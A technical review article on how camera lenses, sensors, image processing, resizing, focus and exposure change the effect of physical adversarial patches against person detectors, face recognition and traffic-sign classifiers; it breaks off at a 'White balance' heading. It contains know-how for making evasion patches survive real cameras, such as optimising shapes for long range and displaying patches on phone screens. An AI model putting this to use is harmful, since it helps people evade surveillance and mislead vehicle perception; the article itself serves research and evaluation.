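# How Camera Hardware and Image Processing Affect the Results of Physical Adversarial Attacks

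## From scene to model input: the camera as part of the experiment

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image or an object, computed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In early examples, an attacker altered the pixel values of an image file by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had recognised the picture no longer did. In a physical attack, the perturbation exists in the world, on a printed sheet, a T-shirt or sometimes the camera's own lens. It reaches the model only through image capture, so any change the camera makes to the picture also affects the perturbation.

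In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed an adversarial patch (a perturbation confined to one region) to hide people from YOLOv2, an object detector that draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a score. The patch was about 40 cm square, for a person to hold in front of the body. They started with random pixels, pasted the patch onto the people in a set of photographs, ran the detector, and used an optimiser to adjust the patch to lower the detector's highest "objectness" score, its estimate that a box contains any object. Two other terms in the objective favoured printable colours and smooth transitions. At each step they also randomly rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, rescaled it, changed its brightness and contrast, and added noise, so that its effect would not depend on exactly how it appeared in the image.

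On the test photographs, the detector found 100% of the people with no patch (because its own output served as the reference), 87.14% with a patch of random noise, and 26.46% with the best patch. These patches were pasted into finished photographs, so they were never captured by a camera. Thys and colleagues report no detection rate for the printed patch, only video footage and the judgement that it seems to work "quite well".

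### The capture chain

A short formula keeps track of where the pattern goes:

$$\text{prediction} = g(h(o(s)))$$

Here *s* is the scene, including the person, the patch, the lighting and the distance. The optics and sensor, *o*, turn the scene into a RAW image, the sensor's readout with a single colour value at each pixel. The image signal processor (ISP), *h*, is the hardware or software that turns the RAW image into an ordinary RGB picture, and *g* is the model. The letters *h* and *g* follow *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021). Compression and resizing often happen inside the ISP, and for convenience *h* includes them even when they happen elsewhere.

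If δ is the perturbation, a digital attack gives the model *h*(*o*(*s*)) + δ, while a physical attack gives it *h*(*o*(*s* + δ)). In the physical case, the plus sign loosely means attaching something to an object. *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction, placing digital attacks after imaging and physical attacks before it. It lists the lens and the image processor among the things that distort a carefully designed pattern and weaken it.

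A digitally pasted patch is not a reliable stand-in for a photographed one. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compared a printed and photographed patch with the same patch warped to the right perspective and pasted into renderings of the same scenes. At distances under a metre and angles above 45 degrees, the pasted patch fooled the classifier in 59.85% of images and the printed one in 0.19%. The difference came from viewing geometry rather than the camera's electronics.

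For years, most work on physical attacks treated *o* and *h* as if they passed the pattern through intact. Phan and colleagues reject that assumption. They found that an ISP can destroy an adversarial pattern, amplify it, or make a pattern adversarial that was not adversarial before processing. Researchers had a practical reason for leaving the ISP out. Attackers usually compute a patch by following gradients, which measure how a small change in the patch changes the model's output, and a hardware ISP is a proprietary unit that provides no gradients. The usual workaround is a proxy ISP, a neural network trained to imitate the real one.

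### From light to a RAW value

Light from the patch first passes through the camera lens, which spreads each point into a small blurred spot, called the point spread function. This blur softens the borders between the patch's colours. The spot also changes shape across the frame, so the lens blurs a patch near the corner differently from one in the centre.

A colour filter array, a mosaic of tiny filters, sits behind the lens because the light-sensitive elements cannot tell colours apart. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a review of camera security in autonomous vehicles, describes the usual arrangement, the Bayer pattern, which has one red, one blue and two green filters in each block of 2 × 2 pixels. Car makers also use variants with clear pixels. The choice of array alone can affect how a camera records an adversarial patch. For example, if a block has one red and three clear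 pixels, green and blue squares that excite the clear pixels equally will give nearly the same readings, and a pattern built on the contrast between them will largely disappear.

Each pixel then counts photons. Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, write the value that comes out at position (*x*, *y*) as

$$I_W(x,y) = b + n_q + \kappa \,\min\Big(e_s,\; n_d + n_I + \sum_{\lambda} e(x,y,\lambda)\Big)$$

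In the formula, *e*(*x*, *y*, λ) is the number of electrons that light of wavelength λ has released at that pixel, and the sum covers all wavelengths that the filter lets through. Dark noise *n_d* and dark current *n_I* add electrons unrelated to the scene. Dark noise is independent of light and follows a normal distribution, while dark current depends on the sensor's temperature and follows a Poisson distribution. The pixel can hold at most *e_s* electrons, its well capacity, and the minimum in the formula cuts off everything above that limit. The gain κ converts the remaining electrons into output units. Rounding to whole numbers adds the quantisation noise *n_q*, and *b* is the black level, the value that the sensor returns in complete darkness.

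Another source of noise in *e* is the random arrival of photons, which makes the count fluctuate even under steady light. *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) stresses that the variance of this noise grows with the arrival rate. For a Poisson count, the standard deviation is the square root of the mean.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a patch. The camera has a black level of 64, a gain of 0.1 and a well capacity of 9,000 electrons, and the dark terms are ignored. A light square of the patch releases 6,000 electrons per pixel and a dark square next to it releases 1,500, so the RAW values are 664 and 214. The difference of 4,500 electrons is 58 times the random fluctuation in the light square. At a hundredth of the light, the counts fall to 60 and 15, and the difference is only about six times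 the fluctuation. A higher gain does not help because it multiplies signal and fluctuation alike. At six times the original light, both squares fill their wells and have a RAW value of 964, so the contrast between them is lost and no later step can restore it.

### From the RAW image to the model's input

The ISP then processes the sensor's output. Its steps and their order vary by manufacturer, and some sensors do part of this processing on the chip, so *o* and *h* are less clearly separated in practice than in the notation. A typical sequence follows.

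Demosaicing comes first and estimates the two missing colour values at each pixel from the neighbouring pixels. A 1920 × 1200 sensor delivers about 2.3 million values and the RGB picture contains about 6.9 million, so the ISP has estimated two thirds of them.

White balance multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate factors so that a grey card looks grey under a yellowish lamp. Colour correction then mixes the three channels through a 3 × 3 matrix to convert the sensor's filter responses to standard colours. A tone curve brightens the shadows and compresses the highlights, usually while the image drops to fewer bits per value. In symbols, a pixel's colour *c* becomes *t*(*MWc*), where *W* holds the white-balance factors, *M* is the matrix and *t* is the curve. Two cameras with different *W*, *M* and *t* will render the same print in different colours. Because *t* is nonlinear,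 a fixed difference between two squares of the patch comes out larger in one part of the brightness range than in another.

Denoising smooths small fluctuations between neighbouring pixels, so it may remove some of a fine adversarial texture, which consists of such fluctuations. Many ISPs also sharpen the image, which amplifies them. Zhang and colleagues separate global changes (brightness, white balance) from local ones (sharpening, noise removal, texture enhancement). Global changes recolour the whole patch, while local ones alter how each pixel relates to its neighbours.

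Lossy compression discards more fine detail, and resizing the picture to fit the model can also discard a lot. *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (Wei, Wang and colleagues) used patches of 300 × 300 pixels, scaled to a fifth of the person's height, and a detector with an input of 640 × 640. If the person is 200 pixels tall in that input, the patch covers 40 × 40 pixels, less than 2% of the pixels in the original design. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) finds that changes of scale, from distance and viewing angle, weaken the adversarial signal.

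Software also commonly uses the finished picture to set exposure and gain for the next one, as Kühr and colleagues describe. A large bright patch can therefore change the settings under which the camera records it.

### What a success rate belongs to

A confound is a factor that varies along with the thing under test, so a reader can mistake one's effect for the other's. In this field, the thing under test is usually a patch, and the confound is everything in *o* and *h*. Suppose one laboratory films its patch with a phone and hides 80% of the people, while another films a different patch with a surveillance camera and hides 40%. The gap may come from the patches or the cameras, and a reader cannot tell which from the two percentages alone.

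A reported success rate depends on the patch, the model and the camera, and a study with one camera cannot separate the camera's effect from the other two. Such a study can fairly compare two patches, because the camera is the same for both, but the ranking may not hold for other cameras. If one patch relies on fine texture and the other on broad areas of colour, a camera with heavier denoising could reverse the ranking.

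When Wei, Wang and colleagues photographed the same scenes with six cameras, the detector's response to people without a patch stayed fairly stable, but its confidence for people with a patch varied considerably. They also reviewed seven patch attacks on person detectors published between 2019 and 2023, and found that none modelled how a camera turns a scene into a digital image or tested the patch on cameras unknown to the attacker. Security research on vehicle cameras has a similar gap, since only five of the 42 papers that Kühr and colleagues classify deal with the image signal processor (ISP).

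Recent papers still tend to attribute an attack's success to the patch. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes printing patched images and photographing them, and takes the effect that remains as evidence that its method learns robust patterns. That may well be right, but a camera that happened to record the pattern favourably would produce the same evidence. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports success for volunteers at different distances and angles, with 20 trials for each combination. Distance and angle are worth varying, but both are part of *s*.

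### Counting the detections that an attack removes

For person detectors, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of detections made without the attack that are lost with it:

$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{TP'}{TP}$$

*TP* counts the correct detections ("true positives") without the attack, and *TP′* counts those with it. Wei, Wang and colleagues use this definition. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) instead defines the ASR person by person, as the fraction of people detected without the attack whom the detector no longer finds with it. The two versions agree when the same people appear in both sets of pictures. If the pictures with and without the patch are different photographs, *TP′* can exceed *TP*, which makes the ASR negative.

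ASR ignores false alarms, while average precision, a common summary of detector accuracy, falls both when the detector misses people and when it draws boxes where it should not. The two metrics can therefore rank attacks differently. In a digital test by Wei, Wang and colleagues, an earlier patch called T-SEA cut average precision to 21.2%, compared with 37.7% for their own patch, but T-SEA's ASR was also lower, at 44.5% compared with 54.4%. T-SEA hid fewer people but made the detector draw many spurious boxes.

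A camera can change these numbers by recording the patch more or less faithfully, which alters the attack, or by changing the model's accuracy on unattacked images, for example because its pictures are dark or blurred. The invented counts below are for 100 people photographed with three cameras.

| Camera | Found without patch | Found with patch | ASR | Missed with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 70% | 70% |
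| B | 60 | 18 | 70% | 82% |
| C | 100 | 80 | 20% | 20% |

With camera C, people without the patch are as easy to detect as with camera A, but the patch mostly fails. Camera B lowers accuracy even on unattacked images. Counting only the people missed with the patch would suggest that the patch works best on camera B, but the detector would have missed 40 of those 82 people even without the patch.

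Yuan and Zhang use "attack success rate" for that raw count of failures, so for attacks meant to make objects disappear, they also report the "attack gain", which is the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it. Attack gain is 70 percentage points for camera A and 42 for camera B, although the ASR as defined above is the same for both. That ASR measures the patch's effect on people the detector would otherwise have found with that camera, while attack gain measures how many more people the detector misses when the patch is present.

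*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) studies patches on the hulls of uncrewed boats. Severe motion blur, scale changes, rotation and low camera angles suppressed some detections even without a patch, and the study attributes those results to the viewing conditions. It calculates attack rates only over images that the detector handles correctly without a patch. With a patch, the smaller of two YOLO detectors lost 6 of 33 detections on those images, and the larger lost 8 of 35.

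Restricting the count in this way does not completely remove the camera's influence, because a detection only counts if its score is above a threshold, which Thys and colleagues set at 0.4. If one camera gives an unpatched person a score of 0.90 and another gives the same person 0.45, both count as correct detections. A patch that lowers any score by 0.1 will then have an ASR of 0% on the first camera and 100% on the second, even though it lowers both scores equally. An experimenter can catch this by recording the unpatched person's score as well as whether the person was detected.

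## Lens, focus and resolution: how much of the pattern is recorded

A patch has detail at many scales, from broad areas of colour to single printed dots. A camera records the broad areas at almost any distance and loses the fine detail first. How much fine detail reaches the model depends on the lens, the focus, how many pixels cover the patch, and how software resizes the picture.

### Blur as lost contrast

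Suppose a perfect lens would give pixel *q* the value *u*(*q*). Through a real lens, pixel *p* receives a weighted average of the values around it:

$$r(p) = \sum_{q} k_p(q)\,u(q), \qquad \sum_{q} k_p(q) = 1$$

The weights *k_p* come from the lens's point spread function. If they were the same at every pixel, the operation would be an ordinary convolution. The subscript *p* indicates that they vary with position, because the spot is usually wider and lopsided near the corners. Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, write blur in this form and note that disc-shaped weights reproduce the blur of an out-of-focus lens.

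The modulation transfer function (MTF) describes the same blur as a loss of contrast. For a pattern of stripes that fade smoothly from light to dark and back, contrast is the difference between the brightest and darkest values divided by their sum. The MTF is the contrast in the image divided by the contrast in the scene at each spatial frequency (the number of light-dark pairs per pixel or per millimetre). It is close to 1 for broad stripes and falls as they get narrower. The MTFs of successive stages multiply, so a lens that keeps 70% of the contrast and a sensor that keeps 80% together keep 56%.

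The pixel grid also sets a hard limit on detail, because each pair of light and dark stripes needs at least two pixels. Finer stripes appear as false, broader ones, known as moiré. Many cameras therefore have a filter in front of the sensor that blurs the image slightly (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*).

Even slight blur can make a patch much less effective. Shao (2023), in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, pasted a patch of 70 × 70 pixels into photographs of 224 × 224 and counted how often a classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen. A Gaussian blur only three pixels wide cut the rate from 89.4% to 47.8%, while adding a constant to all the patch's colour values made almost no difference (90.8%). The same blur cut success from 74.2% to 10.1% for a less conspicuous patch, which used only 24% of the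 brightness range and so had less contrast to lose. These were digital tests with simulated blur, so they don't show how much blur a given camera adds.

Phan and colleagues came closer to changing only the lens. They put two lenses, a commercial Fujinon and a custom-made plastic Cooke triplet (a simple three-element design), on the same model of sensor and photographed adversarial images on a screen, with both lenses in focus. Attacks computed for the Fujinon succeeded in 96.7% of cases through that lens, with a transfer rate of 41.4% to the triplet. Attacks computed for the triplet succeeded in 95.9% of cases through that lens, with a transfer rate of 34.3% to the Fujinon. Phan and colleagues also made attacks meant to work through only one lens. They found different frequency patterns in the perturbations for each lens and attribute these to the optical transfer function, which combines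 the MTF with a measure of how far the lens shifts each set of stripes.

That explanation is plausible, but the triplet also has twice the focal length of the other lens (25 mm against 12.5 mm), so the screen would span twice as many pixels from the same distance. Changing the lens clearly eliminated more than half of these attacks' successes, but some of that loss may come from scale rather than blur.

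### How many pixels fall on the patch

A patch's width in the picture, in pixels, is the focal length in pixels times the patch's real width, divided by its distance from the camera. If a phone takes pictures 4000 pixels wide with a focal length of 3000 pixels, a patch 0.3 m wide at 10 m spans 3000 × 0.3 / 10 = 90 pixels. A webcam with the same field of view and pictures 1920 pixels wide has a focal length of 1440 pixels, so the patch spans about 43 pixels. If the software then shrinks both pictures to a width of 640 pixels for the detector, the patch spans about 14 pixels in each.

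So when a high-resolution and a low-resolution camera have the same field of view, resizing removes most of the difference between them. The blur of each lens remains. Digital zoom can bring the difference back because it crops the picture to its middle before resizing, as the table shows for the same patch.

| Width of patch in pixels | Full picture | Resized to 640 | 3× zoom, then 640 | 6.25× zoom, then 640 |
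|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 90 | 14 | 43 | 90 |
| Webcam | 43 | 14 | 43 | 90, interpolated from 43 |

Up to 3× zoom, both cameras have enough sensor pixels to fill the detector's input. Beyond that, the webcam's software has to interpolate the missing pixels, while the phone still has enough. Some systems for aerial images cut large pictures into tiles instead of shrinking them, so the detector receives the sensor's full resolution.

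The same photograph can also produce two different 14-pixel patches, depending on how it is resized. Going from 4000 pixels to 640 replaces each block of roughly 6 × 6 pixels with a single pixel. A "nearest neighbour" filter keeps one pixel of the block and discards the rest, which can produce moiré, while a "box" filter averages them all.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, tested the effect of resizing on its own. In one digital example, shrinking either the patch or the background image to 89.5% of its size eliminated the attack's effect. This result used the box filter, which weakened the attack least of the six resampling filters they tried. But when Shao enlarged a trained patch from 70 to 112 pixels by interpolation, its success rose from 74.2% to 88.4%. Hartnett and colleagues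 optimised most of their patches at a single scale, which may explain some of the sensitivity, although they report that adding random scaling did not help.

In their physical test, Hartnett and colleagues fixed patches four feet (1.2 m) wide to the roof of a Jeep and filmed it from a drone, mostly at an altitude of 400 feet (122 m). They found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. With the webcam's focal length from the example above, such a patch would span at most 14 pixels, although the design was 160 or 320 pixels wide. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches did produce many false detections, so the prints were usable. But the patches also failed in a phone photograph of the whole Jeep with several of them attached, which makes scale or lighting a likelier cause than the drone's camera. Hartnett and colleagues suspect the same two factors.

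In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018), the software rescaled every satellite image to a fixed size, so an attack of given physical dimensions covered fewer pixels in a larger scene. The results suggest that this lowered the success rate.

### Focus and movement

A lens is sharp at one distance. It turns a point at any other distance into a disc, the circle of confusion, with the diameter

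$$c = \frac{f}{N}\cdot\frac{|d-d_f|}{d}\cdot\frac{f}{d_f-f}$$

where *f* is the focal length, *N* the f-number, *d_f* the distance in focus and *d* the distance of the patch. The first factor, *f*/*N*, is the diameter of the lens opening.

Suppose the phone from the example has a 6 mm lens at f/1.8 and pixels 2 micrometres wide, which gives the focal length of 3000 pixels used above. If its autofocus focuses on something 1 m away and the patch is at 10 m, then *c* = 3.33 mm × 0.9 × 6/994, or about 18 micrometres. The blur is therefore about 9 pixels wide, a tenth of the patch's width, which corresponds to 3 cm on the patch.

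For a uniform disc, the MTF at spatial frequency ν is

$$\mathrm{MTF}(\nu) = \left|\frac{2J_1(\pi c\nu)}{\pi c\nu}\right|$$

where *J*₁ is a Bessel function, a kind of decaying wave. Stripes 3 cm wide on the patch keep 72% of their contrast and stripes 1.5 cm wide keep 18%. At 7.5 mm, 7% is left, and light and dark have changed places.

Resizing the picture would remove much of the detail that this focus error destroys, even if the focus were perfect. In a picture 640 pixels wide, the patch spans 14 pixels, which can hold at most seven light-dark pairs. The narrowest stripes they can show are about 2 cm wide, so the 1.5 cm stripes would be lost. At 2 m, the patch would span 72 pixels of the detector's input, about the size of Shao's. To blur it about as much as Shao's filter did, the phone would have to focus at roughly 40 cm, perhaps on a hand held in front of the lens.

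Focusing beyond the patch blurs it much less than focusing in front of it. With the same lens focused at infinity, a patch at 10 m has a blur disc 2 micrometres across, the width of one pixel. Autofocusing on the background therefore hardly matters here, but autofocusing on a nearby object can blur the patch a lot.

Cameras for driver assistance, drones and self-driving cars typically have fixed focus, which copes better with vibration (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2024, *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*). They rely on depth of field, the range of distances at which objects look acceptably sharp. Because the focus is fixed, blur at a given distance is nearly constant, and an experimenter can measure it once.

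Autofocus makes blur vary from frame to frame. In a common method, the camera moves the lens, checks whether the image's contrast has risen or fallen, and moves the lens again. In dim light or on a plain surface, the contrast measurement is unreliable, and the lens may move back and forth without settling, which is called hunting. A video recorded during hunting contains both sharp and blurred frames of the same patch. When Zhou and colleagues placed an extra lens in front of part of an autofocus camera's view, the camera focused on either the area seen through that lens or the rest of the view, and left the other area blurred.

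None of the studies discussed here isolates the effect of autofocus by comparing locked and automatic focus with the same patch, camera and scene. Shao's simulated blur is the closest substitute.

Movement during the exposure also blurs the patch, because the sensor adds up all the light it receives while the shutter is open. Someone walking across the frame at 1.4 m/s moves 2.8 cm in 1/50 of a second. At 10 m, this smears the phone's image of the patch horizontally by about 8 pixels, nearly the width of the defocus disc. The smear erases narrow vertical stripes but preserves horizontal ones. An exposure of 1/500 of a second shortens the smear to less than a pixel but collects a tenth of the light, which makes photon noise about three times as large relative to the signal. Guo and colleagues used motion blur itself as an attack by computing object or camera movements whose blur misleads a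 classifier.

### Why distance weakens some patches more than others

Several studies find that attacks weaken with distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that the detector's average precision on iPhone 16 Pro photographs rose from 60% at the closest range to 85% at 9 m. *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (2019), which used a Sony α7R, attributes weaker attacks at long range and steep angles to the camera capturing the pattern at lower quality.

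Not every patch weakens steadily with distance. *MVPatch* (2023) compared four patches in 3,984 images taken at 1 to 4 m. Two worked best at 1 m, and the other two worked best at 2 m and were weaker both nearer and farther away. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) found that distance had only a small effect on patches worn on the face. Loss of detail alone would make every patch weaker as it moved away, so the scale at which a pattern works best must also matter.

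Cheng and colleagues designed their attack to address this problem. Earlier attacks imitated a distant patch only by shrinking it. Cheng and colleagues also simulated the blurring filter as an average over a small circle, and the sensor as an average over a square for each pixel. The camera's blur stays the same size on the sensor while the image of the patch shrinks, so they widened both averages in proportion to the shrinkage. They also modelled haze and the phone's own adjustments, such as sharpening and contrast. To fit the simulation's 15 parameters, they printed images and photographed them at distances from 4 to 40 m.

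In tests with volunteers holding patches at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 m, a patch optimised with plain shrinking had an average success rate of 22%, and one optimised with the full simulation reached 65%. Strengthening the random changes in colour and noise during training, the usual remedy for unpredictable conditions, lowered the success rate of an earlier type of patch from 22% to 10% at three times the strength and to 8% at ten times.

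Cheng and colleagues give no success rates for the separate parts of the simulation, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from modelling blur. Removing the phone's adjustments, the camera's blur and the haze one after another raised the simulation's average image error from 0.11 to 0.12, 0.13 and then 0.14. By that measure, the three contribute about equally.

They also found that the coarse shapes that work best up close differ from those that work best far away. Fine texture can also fool the detector up close, but only the coarse shapes remain visible at long range. They therefore optimised the coarse shapes mainly for long range and the fine texture for short range, which raised the average from 65% to 74%. In tests at other distances, the finished patch succeeded 39% of the time at 5 m, 98% at 15 m and 73% at 38 m. It reached 100% at 50 m, but the detector also missed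 98% of people with no patch at that distance. Cheng and colleagues count every missed person as a success, so the 50 m result is almost entirely due to the detector's limited range.

### Total variation loss, and patches on a screen

Attackers have a simpler way to avoid detail that a camera will lose. Total variation (TV) loss is a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, which the optimiser keeps low while it strengthens the attack:

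$$L_{TV} = \sum_{\text{pixels}}\sqrt{\Delta_h^2+\Delta_v^2}$$

Here Δ*_h* is the difference in value between a pixel and its neighbour to the right, and Δ*_v* is the difference between the pixel and its neighbour below.

Yuan and Zhang list total variation (TV) loss among the standard terms for physical patches, and Thys and colleagues used it to encourage smooth transitions in their patch. For a patch of 300 × 300 pixels with ten vertical black and white stripes, the loss is 300 × 9 = 2,700. With a hundred stripes it is 29,700. A single hard edge adds 300, and so does a gradual fade from black to white across the whole patch, so the penalty falls mainly on patterns that alternate many times. The optimiser can also lower the loss by making the pattern fainter. The formula does not include distance or the lens, so a setting that suits a patch at 2 m may leave too much fine detail for 20 m.

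Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Pixels to Reality* that patches shown on a screen do not need TV loss. They reason that smoothness matters less without printing, and that dropping the penalty gives the optimiser more freedom. In their attack, DiPA, a person holds a smartphone near the mouth, and the pattern on its display stops a face-recognition camera from identifying them. They tested the attack with and without TV loss on two online systems and one commercial camera. Similarity measures how closely the patched face matches the same face without the patch, so lower is better for the attacker. Success means that the camera reported a different identity.

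| DiPA patches on a smartphone | With TV loss | Without TV loss |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, Face++ | 0.755 | 0.777 |
| Similarity, MobileFaceNet | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Success on the real camera | 56% | 48% |
| Confidence that a face is present | 61.6 | 62.6 |

The version with TV loss did better on both online systems and on the camera. The version without it led only on the last measure, whether the camera still detects a face. Both versions beat the older attacks, the best of which succeeded 28% of the time, so an attack of this kind can work without TV loss. The results do not support the stronger claim that removing TV loss improves transfer to unknown systems.

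These results do not establish that TV loss helps, either. Five volunteers each used five patches per version, and every success rate in the comparison is a multiple of 1/25. If Leonenkova and colleagues counted successes by patch, the versions differ by two patches on the camera, 14 against 12.

Displaying a patch on a screen avoids the limits of a printer, but not those of the lens, the pixel grid and resizing. During optimisation in DiPA, Leonenkova and colleagues shrank each high-resolution patch to suit face-recognition models that accept only 112 × 112 pixels. They used median pooling, which replaces each block of pixels with its middle value, so the models never received the finest detail, with or without TV loss. A camera instead averages the light from a block, and this average is closest to the median when the block is nearly uniform. TV loss makes blocks more uniform, which might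 explain its small advantage on the real camera. Leonenkova and colleagues did not test printed versions of the same patches, so their results do not show whether TV loss matters less on a screen than on paper.

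## Exposure, white balance and tone: how the pattern's contrast and colour change

A patch can be large and sharp in the image the model receives and still have the wrong contrast or colours. Cameras set their exposure and white balance from the scene, which includes the patch.

### Automatic exposure

Automatic exposure is a feedback loop. The camera measures the average brightness of a frame (metering), compares it with a target, and adjusts the shutter time and gain for the next frame. A simple version is

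$$E_{k+1} = E_k\left(\frac{m^*}{m_k}\right)^{a}$$

where *E_k* is the exposure of frame *k* (shutter time multiplied by gain), *m_k* is its metered brightness and *m*\* is the target. The exponent *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the camera reacts. Photographers count exposure in stops, and one stop is a factor of two.

Auto-exposure takes time to settle. According to *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), bursts of light can disrupt a vehicle camera's exposure for one to six seconds, during which the vehicle cannot detect objects.

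A patch can shift the exposure too. Suppose a scene reflects 20% of the light on average, and someone holds up a pale patch that reflects 80% and fills a fifth of the metered area. The average rises to 32%, so the camera cuts the exposure to 0.2/0.32, or 62.5%, of its previous value, a drop of about two thirds of a stop. Everything in the image gets darker, including the person's face and legs. A black patch of the same size that reflects 2% lowers the average only to 16.4%, so the camera adds just 0.3 stops. If the pale patch fills 1% of the area, the shift is only 0.04 stops, but it can be larger in the many cameras that give extra weight to the centre of the frame, where the person with the patch often stands.

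If the patch changes the camera's automatic exposure, the photographs with and without it also differ in exposure, and a simple comparison includes the effect of that difference in the patch's measured effect. Locking the exposure prevents this, as does giving the person in the control photograph a plain patch of the same size and average brightness.

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) attacked traffic-sign classifiers with a spinning fan of infrared LEDs, which draws a bright disc or a set of sectors in front of the sign. Larger fans gave off more light, and the camera's exposure control compensated, so the brightness of the pictures varied with fan size.

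Two cameras can also reach the same brightness with different settings. One may use a long exposure time, which blurs a moving patch more, while the other uses a short exposure time with a higher gain, which leaves more photon noise relative to the signal.

### The tone curve and clipping

The table shows two pairs of neighbouring squares in a patch, one pair light and the other dark, at three exposures. The example uses a tone curve that converts a linear value *x* between 0 and 1 to 255 × *x*^(1/2.2).

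| Linear values | One stop less | As metered | One stop more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 148 and 177 | 202 and 243 | 255 and 255 |
| 0.04 and 0.08 | 43 and 59 | 59 and 81 | 81 and 111 |

With one stop more light, the linear values of the light squares would be 1.2 and 1.8. Both exceed the maximum, so they clip to 255 and the difference between them disappears. The extra light also increases the difference between the dark squares from 22 to 30. A patch can therefore lose its pattern in the light areas and gain contrast in the dark ones.

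Below the clipping point, an extra stop of exposure multiplies every output value by about 1.37 and leaves the ratios between squares unchanged. Clipping also changes hue, because each colour channel clips separately. With one more stop, an orange with linear values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 becomes a pale yellow with values of 1, 1 and 0.6.

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) come closest to varying exposure alone. They photographed a fixed indoor scene with a webcam at a constant shutter time and varied the room light from 4 to 61 lux. For a still scene, this has nearly the same effect on the RAW image as changing the shutter time in steady light. They set the exposure to look natural at a reading of 15 (the paper gives the unit as nits here and as lux elsewhere). If that means 15 lux, the brightest setting was two stops overexposed. They repeated the brightness tests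 with a second webcam.

One of the printed patches that Schack and colleagues tested was meant to suppress every detection in the scene, wherever the patch was placed. It stopped working once the image began to clip, and the detector then did as well as with no patch. Dimming the room made little difference. When they pasted the same patch in digitally and changed the brightness in software, it worked at every brightness level, so a digital test would have missed the failure.

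Their other type of patch overlaps a single object, and its results are less consistent. The table shows the detector's confidence in three of the objects, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Condition | Picture of a person | Bottle | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch, normal light | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Patch, 6 lux | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Patch, 15 lux | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
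| Patch, 61 lux | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

More light strengthened the attack on the person and the bottle, and weakened it on the racket. Schack and colleagues suggest that these patches had fewer light spots and so clipped less, but they say the opposite trends need further testing. They report the detector's confidence without a patch only for normal light, so overexposure alone may have made the picture of the person harder to detect.

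Shao found that a patch remains almost as effective after a uniform colour shift. This is consistent with the clipping result, because Shao chose the added constant so that no colour value would overflow and be clipped.

Automatic exposure can also help an attack. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) used a printed patch on the road to mislead a lane-centring system, and tested the patch under 12 light levels. The paper suggests that automatic exposure made the attack more robust by keeping the model's input at a similar brightness across these levels.

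That works for a print because a print only reflects light. If the room light falls to an eighth and the camera raises the exposure by three stops, the print looks about the same as before. A screen or an LED keeps its own brightness, so the same three stops make it eight times brighter in the picture. Kühr and colleagues' infrared fan shows how this helps the attacker in the dark and hinders them in brighter light. They measure success as the share of video frames that the classifier gets wrong. With a full disc in front of a speed-limit sign at 5 m, success rose from 3% in the indoor day test to 100% at night for one classifier, and from 4% to 88% for another. They also found a stronger effect at close range, which they attribute to the LEDs being more noticeable.

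But with two sectors in front of a stop sign at 15 m, the attack's success rate against the second classifier fell from 97% to 0.2% at night. Kühr and colleagues say the exposure no longer lasted at least one turn of the fan, as their timing condition requires. Exposures are usually longer at night, which should make that condition easier to meet. More likely, the exposure lasted longer than one turn and the sectors overlapped. The light and the exposure changed together in these tests, so their effects cannot be separated.

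Other attacks use flickering light, and their success depends directly on the shutter time. The attack in *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) succeeded 84% of the time with a shutter time of 1/2000 of a second and 72% at 1/750.

### Why two cameras give the same ink different colours

In the colour chain *t*(*MWc*), cameras differ in the white balance *W*, the colour matrix *M* and the tone curve *t*, and they already differ in the demosaiced RAW colour *c*. For each channel *k* (red, green or blue),

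$$c_k = \int L(\lambda)\,R(\lambda)\,S_k(\lambda)\,d\lambda$$

*L* is the lamp's spectrum, *R* is the share of light that the ink reflects at each wavelength, and *S_k* is the sensor's sensitivity through that colour filter. For a given print and lamp, *L* and *R* are the same for every camera, but *S_k* depends on the sensor and its filters.

For example, one ink might reflect 60% of the light in a shorter-wavelength red band and 20% in a longer-wavelength one, while another ink does the reverse. A camera whose red filter weights both bands equally records 0.4 for each ink. A camera that gives the bands weights of 0.25 and 0.75 records 0.3 for the first ink and 0.5 for the second. If the inks also match in green and blue, a pattern made of the two appears only in the second camera's image. No white balance or colour matrix can restore the pattern in the first camera's image, because that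 camera recorded no difference between the inks.

Manufacturers choose *M* to reproduce common colours fairly accurately. A 3 × 3 matrix cannot do this for every ink, and the saturated colours typical of adversarial patches are among the harder ones to reproduce.

### White balance

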